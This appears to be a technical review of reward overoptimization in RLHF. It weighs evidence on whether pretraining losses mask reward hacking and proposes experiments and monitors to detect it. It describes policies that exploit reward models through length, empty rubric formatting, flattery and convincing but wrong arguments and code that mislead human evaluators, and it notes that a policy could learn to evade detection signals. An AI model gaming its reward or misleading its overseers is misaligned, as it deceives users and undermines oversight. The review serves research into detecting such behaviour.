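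Both scores come from the same questions and the same responses. A developer who graded HealthBench-Hard with the cheap judge would have seen the score climb throughout training. A benchmark therefore needs both good questions and grading that is free of the errors the policy has learned to exploit.

The gold judge is also a language model. A fixed difference in strictness can't explain why its scores fell while the other judge's rose, but it might have given lower scores because the style of the answers changed. Nearly every result also comes from a single run. The benchmarks were close to the training task, so the experiments don't show whether the medical policy also became worse at unrelated tasks such as translation.

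Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, changes the reward itself by leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each training step. They did not test an auxiliary loss. Dropping about half the criteria raised the science policy's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4 to 57.4 percent and narrowed the gap from 37.2 to 29.5 points. In this case a higher benchmark score came with less exploitation, so a recovered score isn't by itself a sign of exploitation.

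### A reward for length

The flaw in a learned reward is usually hard to identify, so it is hard to tell whether a benchmark has registered it. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, avoided this problem by writing reward functions by hand. The simplest was the number of words in the response divided by 100. Others also penalized repetition or rewarded relevance to the question. The final version rewarded length only on open-ended questions, and rewarded similarity to a reference answer on questions that call for a definite answer.

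In one experiment, 7B Llama 2 models were trained with PPO, and a 34B reward model, Starling, served as the gold reward. With the reward for length alone, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, which is overoptimization by definition.

They then ran two kinds of outside test. Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI) is a collection of language tasks, here without solved examples in the prompt, and its ROUGE-L score measures how far an answer overlaps with a reference answer. The other test was AlpacaEval, for which GPT-4 also judged what share of the sentences in the responses were relevant to the question:

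| Reward used in PPO | SuperNI (ROUGE-L) | AlpacaEval wins (%) | Relevant sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 34.9 | 23.2 | 88.2 |
| Length | 7.4 | 24.1 | 64.5 |
| Length with a repetition penalty | 13.1 | 41.6 | 81.3 |
| Final hand-written reward | 34.9 | 37.2 | 86.4 |
| The gold reward model | 17.3 | 44.0 | 87.3 |

The reward for length cut the policy's SuperNI score by almost four fifths but slightly raised its AlpacaEval win rate, even though more than a third of its sentences were off topic. Two benchmarks could also disagree when GPT-4 judged both. When Kim and Seo trained on a different set of prompts, the length reward raised the policy's Vicuna-Bench score from 50.0 to 67.5 but lowered its MT-Bench score from 3.9 to 3.4.

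SuperNI probably registered this exploit because its ROUGE-L scoring penalizes extra words. If the reference answer has two words and a forty-word response includes both, the usual form of ROUGE-L gives about 10 points out of 100. A policy that writes long responses therefore scores badly even when they contain the correct answer, so the fall to 7.4 doesn't show how much ability the model lost.

The last row of the table makes it hard to infer exploitation from a benchmark score. When Kim and Seo trained a policy on the gold reward model itself, its SuperNI score fell by half, to 17.3. The proxy and gold rewards are identical in that run, so by the experiment's standard there was nothing to exploit. (Starling, the gold model, surely has faults, but it can't measure them.) The policy trained on length with a repetition penalty scored 13.1, not far below, and a developer who saw only these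 two scores could not tell which policy had the flawed reward.

Kim and Seo treat all these falls as an alignment tax, even the one from the pure length reward, which they had deliberately made flawed. Ouyang and colleagues had interpreted InstructGPT's lower scores the same way. This is evidence against the second condition, since "alignment tax" is a familiar term for a benchmark fall after RLHF and doesn't imply that anything is wrong with the reward.

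Training with the final hand-written reward kept the SuperNI score at its original level without an auxiliary pretraining loss. The training objective included a KL penalty, but the experiment compares rewards and doesn't show what the penalty contributed.

### Wrong answers that people approve

A policy can also exploit its reward while its benchmark scores stay level. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this in two tasks with known right answers. One 7B model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Another 7B model wrote programs.

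The reading task used two rewards, one from a model trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other from a model trained on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the problem's two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

After PPO, people judged the outputs without knowing whether they came from the policy or from the initial model. The 35 reading evaluators had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten programming evaluators were students who had ten minutes per program and could run tests of their own. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three experiments, but approval did. The table gives the evaluators' error rates in percent, before and after RLHF. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong:

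| | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. The policy's wrong arguments had become more consistent and cited invented evidence that people found convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

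A benchmark that counts correct answers would have shown almost no change here. The problem is visible only when correctness is compared with approval, which rose while correctness did not. This weakens the best argument for InstructGPT's pretraining loss, which relied on human ratings as a rough gold reward, because steady ratings are less reassuring if RLHF can make raters worse at spotting errors.

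However, there are serious doubts about the reading experiments. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each passage to about 482 tokens, although the average passage has about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. In most cases, neither the policy nor the reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones, so the policy had little to learn except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up with the general reward, the policy answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

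They then gave both networks the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, along with the proxy reward. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but the new model or the reasoning must have mattered too. When they truncated the passage again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. They also count only falling accuracy as hacking, but the proxy-gold gap still widens when the proxy reward rises and accuracy stays level.

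Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the experiment with the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. About a third of the programming prompts were truncated, but in the forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that experiment. In a reply included in the post, the original researchers argue that truncation is common in popular training software and that people short of time can't check a long article either.

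The programming result is thus the better evidence that RLHF can teach a policy to produce errors that people miss. Wen and colleagues also trained a policy to pass all the tests instead of the two easiest. Its correctness rose, and its wrong programs misled evaluators much less often. This suggests that the weak reward, rather than RL itself, caused the problem. Wen and colleagues did not compare runs with and without an auxiliary loss, so their experiment can't show whether such a loss would have made the errors easier or harder to notice.

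### The GPT-4o update

Developers' decisions about a real product are better evidence on the second condition than any laboratory study. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Among other changes, that update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

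Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including on tests of behaviour, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also compared a small number of users' reactions to the new model with reactions to the existing version, and users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it.

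The first condition fails here because the scores didn't fall, so an auxiliary loss had no drop to hide. The account does support a weaker worry, that good results can outweigh a warning developers already have. But users' reactions decided the matter, not the capability scores. The measures in the user test included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the reward. If people tend to reward agreement, the test would favour a flattering model for the same reason that training did. HealthBench-Hard has the same defect when the judge used in training also grades the benchmark.

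OpenAI doesn't say which auxiliary losses it used, if any, and doesn't report any runs that varied them. The offline scores may have looked good simply because flattery doesn't interfere with mathematics or coding.

### Extra data that repairs only what it covers

An auxiliary loss can hide reward overoptimization only if it can improve a measurement without improving the behaviour being measured. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found something like this in *Selective Generalization*, though they studied supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward model and so no reward to exploit. They wanted a model to learn from new data without also learning bad behaviour that the data might encourage elsewhere, and they used only a small set of well-behaved examples to prevent it.

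In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, which also makes a model behave badly on other subjects. About 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers were mixed in to confine the damage to medicine, but behaviour on other subjects got slightly worse, if anything. Giving the examples more weight improved that behaviour, but the model then learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty toward the initial model, computed on the same examples, gave a better trade-off between the two. A larger and more varied set of examples also worked better than the original set.

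In their second experiment, on flattery, they trained a 2B model on greatest common divisor problems in which some users proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always correct during training, so the model learned to agree, and it went on to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected. Examples of an assistant correcting a user stopped this only when they were about divisor problems, not when they were about capital cities. The results varied a lot between the six random seeds, so the comparison between methods is uncertain.

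A toy version shows the mechanism more clearly. The researchers trained a model to name a colour for each point on a plane, using a rule that depended on the category of an accompanying word. They then retrained it with new colours for words about positive emotions, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples with a single word from another category, such as foods, restored the correct colours for that word but not for most other foods. With five words instead of one, accuracy began to recover even in categories absent from the added examples.

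The model would have looked fully repaired in a test that used only the added word. A pretraining loss might mislead developers similarly, by restoring performance on benchmark questions that look like ordinary text while the policy's responses to users remain distorted. The comparison is limited, though, because InstructGPT's pretraining loss used far more, and more varied, text than these few hundred examples, and the toy model suggests that repairs spread further as the data grow. The model in these experiments also lost good behaviour it once had, which is closer to forgetting than to exploiting a reward.

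### Which exploits lower a score

Exploitation lowers a benchmark score when the benchmark's prompts elicit the exploit and the grading penalizes it. An exploit that makes answers wrong or incoherent will usually meet both conditions if the benchmark resembles the training task and its grading doesn't share the reward's errors. Examples include the science policy's placeholder lists and, in the gradient regularization experiments, the brackets and invented tags that filled the mathematics policy's answers.

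Most benchmarks are unlikely to detect flattery. A question about the date of a treaty contains no opinion to agree with, so a model that has learned to flatter users can answer it as well as before. Accuracy tests can detect persuasive errors but don't measure their persuasiveness, because a wrong answer scores zero however convincing the argument for it is. Excessive length may lower a score, leave it unchanged or raise it. ROUGE-L penalizes a long answer to a short question, a multiple-choice test that reads only the chosen letter is unaffected, and a judge may score the longer answer higher for its detail.

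Flattery and persuasive errors barely show up in capability benchmark scores even without an auxiliary loss, so adding one can hide much less than the strong claim suggests. It could conceal an exploit that makes answers wrong or empty if it restored the benchmark scores without changing the responses users get. Human raters would still notice if those responses were plainly incoherent.

The benchmark's format would matter too. Suppose a developer adds a pretraining loss while training a policy on medical rubrics, and the policy still learns to fill its advice with empty headings. It might keep its score on a medical exam formatted like its pretraining data. But its score on HealthBench-Hard should still fall when a strong judge grades it, because that benchmark tests the kind of advice that the reward has distorted.

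## Measurements that separate preserved capability from hidden overoptimization

If benchmark scores recover after a developer adds a pretraining loss, the policy may still be exploiting its reward. To check, the developer can repeat the run in four versions: with neither the pretraining loss nor the KL penalty, with each alone, and with both. Everything else stays the same, including the starting model, the reward model and the prompts.

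### The crossed experiment

Each of the four versions needs several random seeds, because RLHF runs can differ a good deal by chance. Five seeds per version make twenty runs. Ten of these include a given term and ten leave it out, so all twenty help measure that term's effect. Crossing the terms also shows whether the effect of one depends on the other, which two separate experiments could not show.

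The extra text has to be real pretraining text. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes an objective with a PTX term but computes it on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, because the pretraining data was unavailable to its developers. That makes it a supervised loss on answers, much closer to the SFT term. The developer should also choose a learning rate at which all four versions are stable, because some InstructGPT models diverged without the pretraining loss at rates that were stable with it. Otherwise the pretraining loss would get credit for preventing damage that a lower learning rate also prevents.

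The developer takes five measurements at each saved checkpoint. The first is proxy reward on fresh responses to held-out prompts. If the pretraining loss sharply lowers proxy reward, the policy may exploit its reward less only because it has learned less. The second is gold reward on the same responses, which shows how much of the proxy gain is real. The third is KL divergence from the initial policy on the RL prompts. It can rule out the simplest explanation for a higher gold reward, which is that the pretraining loss kept the policy closer to where it started.

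KL divergence on unrelated text shows whether the policy has changed where the reward never applied. It should be computed as KL(reference ‖ policy), which is high when the policy has stopped producing text that the reference model produces. A low value on web text is almost guaranteed when the pretraining loss trains on web text, so the sample should include other material, such as dialogues or a language missing from the mixture. Capability benchmarks come last. If scores stay level when answers are graded on content rather than format, the policy has had no large loss of the tested abilities, but it may still be exploiting the reward.

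Gold reward needs to be measured even when KL divergence is recorded, because a policy can have a very large KL divergence without having overoptimized its reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares policies trained without a KL penalty. One trained on an ordinary proxy reached a KL divergence of 192.6 nats and beat human-written responses only 7.2 percent of the time. Another, trained on a reward model designed to avoid overestimates, reached 114.0 nats and won 40.8 percent of the time.

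### Defining and calibrating the gap

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the signed proxy gap of a policy $\pi$ as its average proxy reward $\hat J$ minus its average true reward $J$. Since the gap may already exist before training, he suggests also reporting its change from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$g(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi),\qquad \Delta g(\pi)=g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)$$

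In an experiment, gold reward takes the place of $J$. (Wang and colleagues subtract in the other order, so in their notation a growing overestimate makes the gap more negative.)

Subtracting the starting gap removes a constant offset. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus 3 for every response, it ranks all responses correctly, and $\Delta g$ is zero throughout training. Subtraction does not correct for a difference in units. If the proxy rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1, but a proxy point equals half a gold point, the two gains are the same size and the gap appears to grow by 1 only because the units differ.

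One way to calibrate the scores is to have people choose between pairs of responses from the starting model, then rescale each reward so that differences in its scores best predict those choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer should fix this scale before training. Refitting it at every checkpoint would hide overoptimization, because once higher proxy scores no longer go with better responses, the best-fitting multiplier is close to zero and the rescaled proxy shows almost no gain.

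Even a calibrated gap between proxy and gold reward doesn't show by itself whether users benefit. The gap grows by 1 when the proxy rises by 2 and gold reward rises by 1, which helps users, but also when the proxy rises by 0.2 and gold reward falls by 0.8, which hurts them. The gap can also shrink because both rewards have collapsed. Wahi therefore insists on reporting the two rewards separately.

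His paper contains no new experiments on language models, but it does include a bound that shows why KL distance can't stand in for the gap. If the proxy's errors all lie in a range of width $M$, then

$$|\Delta g(\pi)|\le M\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)/2}$$

With both rewards between 0 and 1, errors run from −1 to 1 and $M$ is 2. At 0.02 nats, the gap can change by at most 0.2. At 10 nats, the bound is about 4.5, which is uninformative because such errors can never change the average by more than 2. Most of the RLHF runs discussed so far went well beyond the range where the bound is useful.

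### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this table are invented. They show averages over five seeds when each version passes 20 nats on the RL prompts, with both rewards on a calibrated scale that starts at zero:

| Invented results at 20 nats | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Growth of the gap | KL on unrelated text | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (0 nats) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 60 |
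| Neither term | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.30 | 48 |
| Pretraining loss | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.04 | 59 |
| KL penalty | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.28 | 49 |
| Both terms | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.04 | 59 |

Suppose also that at 10 nats, gold reward was 0.9 in every version and proxy reward was lower than at 20 nats. All four policies are then overoptimizing by 20 nats.

Without the KL penalty, the pretraining loss recovers 11 of the 12 lost benchmark points but does not change the gap between proxy and gold reward. A developer who looked only at the last column would think the problem was solved. If the loss had instead raised gold reward to 1.3 with the proxy still at 2.0, the gap would have grown by 0.7, half as much, and the loss would have reduced exploitation as well as protecting benchmark scores.

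The KL penalty in this example behaves as it did for Gao and colleagues, raising proxy reward at a given distance but not gold reward. It would look better in a comparison at equal proxy reward, because the penalized runs reach a proxy score of 2.0 before they reach 20 nats, and past the peak in gold reward, a shorter distance means a higher gold reward. Before the peak, the same comparison would make the penalty look worse. Results at equal proxy reward are still worth reporting, because any difference in gold reward is then exactly a difference in the gap between proxy and gold reward, but the developer has to say where on the gold reward curve the comparison falls.

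Real results would not match so closely. If the gap's growth had a standard deviation of 0.2 across seeds, twenty runs would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±0.19 for the effect of the pretraining loss. That could rule out a large reduction in a gap of 1.4, but could miss a reduction of 0.1.

### Reading the results

The table below describes the effect of adding a term to a run whose benchmark scores had fallen, and compares gold reward at equal KL:

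| | Gold reward rises | Gold reward stays the same | Gold reward falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmarks recover** | The term protects the tested abilities and leads to better responses | The term protects the tested abilities but does not improve responses | The term buys benchmark scores with worse responses, so the recovery is misleading |
| **Benchmarks stay low** | The term improves responses without restoring the tested abilities | The term does no more for responses than stopping earlier would | The term makes responses worse and restores nothing |

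Most of these conclusions also require measuring the proxy reward. If gold reward stays the same and proxy reward falls, the auxiliary term has reduced exploitation by removing gains that were worthless to users, but the answers are no better. If both rewards rise and proxy reward rises more, the answers are better but the gap between the two rewards has grown.

In published results, the effect of the KL penalty varies with its strength. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. That looks like reduced exploitation, but without a comparison at equal KL, it could also be the effect of stopping sooner. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) varied the penalty in a run with a gold reward model and found that it helped up to a weight of 0.001, but that higher weights considerably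 reduced final performance.

A penalty can also undo an improvement. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way*, training had made reward hacks rarer among the accepted answers than they were in the base model. A strong KL penalty pulled the policy back toward the base model's mixture, and true accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent over ten seeds. Because a term's effect can change sign like this, an experiment that tests only one nonzero weight might miss the useful range. Testing two or three weights for each term would be much safer.

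### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary the pretraining loss, the term at the centre of the dispute, while measuring gold reward during training. Ouyang and colleagues varied the loss but collected human ratings only for finished models. Gao and colleagues tracked gold reward but apparently left the loss out.

Compute is probably not the obstacle, since Miao and colleagues ran their simulations with a 1.4B policy and a 7B gold reward model, which are small by current standards. The experiment also needs a policy whose pretraining text is public, and OpenLLaMA-3B, which Lin and colleagues used to study the alignment tax, meets that requirement. A minimal version would fix the KL penalty, train with three or four values of $\gamma$ including zero, and plot both rewards and the benchmark scores against KL.

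### Reward models trained on held-out comparisons

An ordinary training run has no gold reward model, because the developer is usually already training against the best reward model they have. The easiest substitute is to split the human comparisons in half and train a reward model on each half. The policy trains against one, and the other only scores its responses. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this to test how robust their RLHF runs were.

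The method catches errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half of the data. If a bad kind of response won a few comparisons in one half by luck, it is unlikely to have done so in the other, so the two scores will diverge once the policy starts to exploit the error. A widening gap is therefore good evidence of exploitation.

Agreement between the two reward models is much weaker evidence, because annotators who like flattery will like it in both halves of the data. Splitting the data by annotator instead of at random helps a little, but not much if annotators have similar tastes. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of contractors left out of training 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for contractors whose choices they had trained on. Both halves also contain responses from early policies, so the two models may make the same mistakes about the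 stranger responses that a later policy produces. Each model has only half the data, which makes the training reward easier to exploit.

### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

Miao and colleagues look for exploitation inside the reward model. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short noisy vector, and a small network predicts the reward from that vector. Training favours vectors that predict people's choices and penalizes any other information they carry about the response. Responses from the supervised model occupy a compact region of the space of these vectors, called the latent space, and overoptimized responses tend to land outside that region.

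To turn this into a number, Miao and colleagues group the policy's responses into clusters and compute the Cluster Separation Index:

$$\text{CSI}=\sum_i |C_i|\,d_i$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of responses in cluster $i$ and $d_i$ is the distance from its centre to the nearest response of the supervised model. If a hundred responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.2, the index is 20. If ten of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 5, it becomes $90\times0.2+10\times5=68$.

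Miao and colleagues checked the outliers against labels from GPT-4, which they asked to flag excessive caution, departures from the request, and repetitive or meaningless text. Most of the responses GPT-4 flagged lay far from the supervised model's. In a run on helpfulness prompts with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The index can therefore monitor a policy trained on a different reward model. A developer could apply it to all four versions of the crossed experiment.

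The index has a serious weakness, though, because it measures distance to the *nearest* supervised response. If the supervised model flatters users even occasionally, a cluster of flattering replies will lie close to one of its flattering responses and add almost nothing to the index, however common flattery becomes. GPT-4's instructions didn't mention flattery, so the validation would not have revealed this. The index could also wrongly count a good response of a new kind as an outlier. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the index reacts with some delay and requires generating and scoring test responses. It also depends on the bottleneck, because in ordinary reward models outliers correspond only weakly to overoptimized responses.

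### The policy's hidden states

Another source of evidence is the policy's hidden states, the internal activations from which it predicts the next token. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared these states for pairs of responses. Pairs with the same human preference label had more similar states than pairs with different labels, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Pairs with more similar states also received closer scores from the reward model.

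Huang and colleagues feed the last layer's states into the reward model and retrain a small part of the reward model at every step. With an 8B Llama 3 policy and the RL algorithm RLOO, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 28.4 to 34.5 percent. Feeding in the states without retraining lowered it to 24.4 percent, about the same as feeding in random noise (25.4 percent). So the states carry useful information, but the reward model has to be trained to use it.

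They did not test hidden states as a stand-alone alarm, and there is reason to doubt that the states would work as one. The states track both the reward model's scores and people's preferences, and exploitation occurs when those two diverge. The retraining doesn't supply independent judgments either, because it labels the response with the highest reward score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected.

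Wang and colleagues describe a simpler signal called energy loss. When a policy begins to ignore the user's request and fall back on a high-scoring template, the summed size of the activations in its final layer drops sharply compared with the supervised model. Measuring this takes almost no extra computation because the activations are already available. But the signal would probably miss flattery, because a flattering policy has to attend closely to the user's opinion in order to agree with it. The gradient norm might similarly miss any error that is broad and flat. Wang and colleagues also warn that a signal used to stop or penalize training becomes a target itself, and the policy may learn to exploit the reward without triggering the signal.

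### Reward-model accuracy on fresh responses

Developers commonly test a reward model by counting how often it agrees with people about which of two responses is better. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well this accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. They trained ten reward models on comparisons with different shares of flipped labels, then treated each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. For each pair, they trained one policy on the proxy and another on the gold model, then divided the first policy's gain in gold reward by the second's.

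The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. If gold reward were normally distributed and the proxy's only flaw were independent normal noise, accuracy would determine the result. With best-of-n sampling, a proxy that is right 75 percent of the time would then achieve about 71 percent of the gain from selecting on the gold model, and gold reward would not eventually decline. In the experiments, proxies of similar accuracy produced quite different results. Gold reward hardly fell under strong selection with one gold model, but it fell for nearly every proxy with another. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also reports that a strong score on preference tests doesn't guarantee a useful reward for RLHF.

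The reward model's accuracy is more informative when measured on the current policy's responses. In the earlier example with a good, an empty and an exploitative response, the reward model correctly ranks 99.6 percent of unequal pairs from the reference model, because the exploit almost never appears. It correctly ranks only about 2 percent of those from the policy at $\beta=0.3$, which gives the exploit 60 percent of the time. Wen, Lou and colleagues tried sampling test responses from the model they later optimized. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, to 0.65, and fell for best-of-n, to 0.64. However, those responses seem to come from the model before optimization, so they would not contain the exploits it learned later.

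This test requires new labels for the fresh responses, so it is a small gold measurement, not a substitute for one. Four hundred labelled pairs give a standard error of about two percentage points. The pairs should also include responses from the reference model, because if every response from the current policy flatters the user equally, the reward model may rank those responses correctly against each other while scoring them all too high.

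### When the gold model shares the proxy's errors

Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy. Coste and colleagues explain that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. But size doesn't make two models' errors independent. Write each score as the true quality $q$, plus an error $s$ common to both models, plus an error of its own:

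$$\hat r=q+s+e_{\text{proxy}},\qquad r_{\text{gold}}=q+s+e_{\text{gold}}$$

The measured gap between the proxy and gold scores is $e_{\text{proxy}}-e_{\text{gold}}$, so any error the two models share cancels. If a policy learns flattery that lowers true quality by 1 while both models overrate it by 3, both scores rise by 2 and the gap does not grow. This would count as a success in the table of patterns. The risk is greatest for an auxiliary loss that steers the policy away from errors only the proxy makes and toward errors both models share, because it would appear to reduce exploitation.

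Adding judges only helps if they make different mistakes, and as Wahi notes, new test questions don't help if the same biased judge grades them. Measuring an outcome that nobody optimized is more useful. Wahi cites a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by imitating words the judge rated highly. The system's precision at finding defects, measured separately, did not change.

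Some checks need no gold model. Wang and colleagues describe stress tests that make controlled changes to the policy's responses, altering the formatting of some and damaging the content of others. If the reward changes more with the formatting than with the content, it is open to exploitation, regardless of how a second model scores the responses. To test for flattery, the developer can ask the same question twice, with the user favouring opposite answers, and count how often the policy agrees both times.

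### Testing whether a lost ability is recoverable

The crossed experiment shows whether the pretraining loss keeps benchmark scores up, but not whether a policy trained without that loss no longer has the ability or has only stopped using it. The developer can test this by trying to restore that policy's scores.

Prompting with solved examples is the first test to run, because it leaves the weights unchanged and a large recovery shows that the capability survived. A failure is harder to interpret. RLHF can also weaken the prompt's influence, so a policy that ignores the examples may still have the ability. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) distinguishes this loss of in-context steerability (how far the prompt can shift the model's default answers) from a collapse in the default answers themselves.

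The test that Zheng and colleagues used avoids that problem. They briefly retrained a copy of the model on half of the questions and tested it on the rest. For a skill such as translation, the test needs a control to show how much the retraining itself teaches. The developer could retrain the policy on the same number of examples in a language that the pretrained model barely knew. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the French score fell from 60 to 48 during RL and returns to 58 after retraining, while the control language gains 2 points. Then about 8 of the 12 lost points seem to reflect an ability that the policy still had.

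The developer should then measure both rewards on the retrained copy, because retraining could undo some of what the model learned in RL, good or bad, and that could shift the gold reward. If the benchmark scores recover and neither reward changes, the loss of performance and the exploitation were separate problems in that run. A short repair after RL could then replace the pretraining loss and use much less compute, but fixing the exploitation would still require a better reward model or new comparisons.
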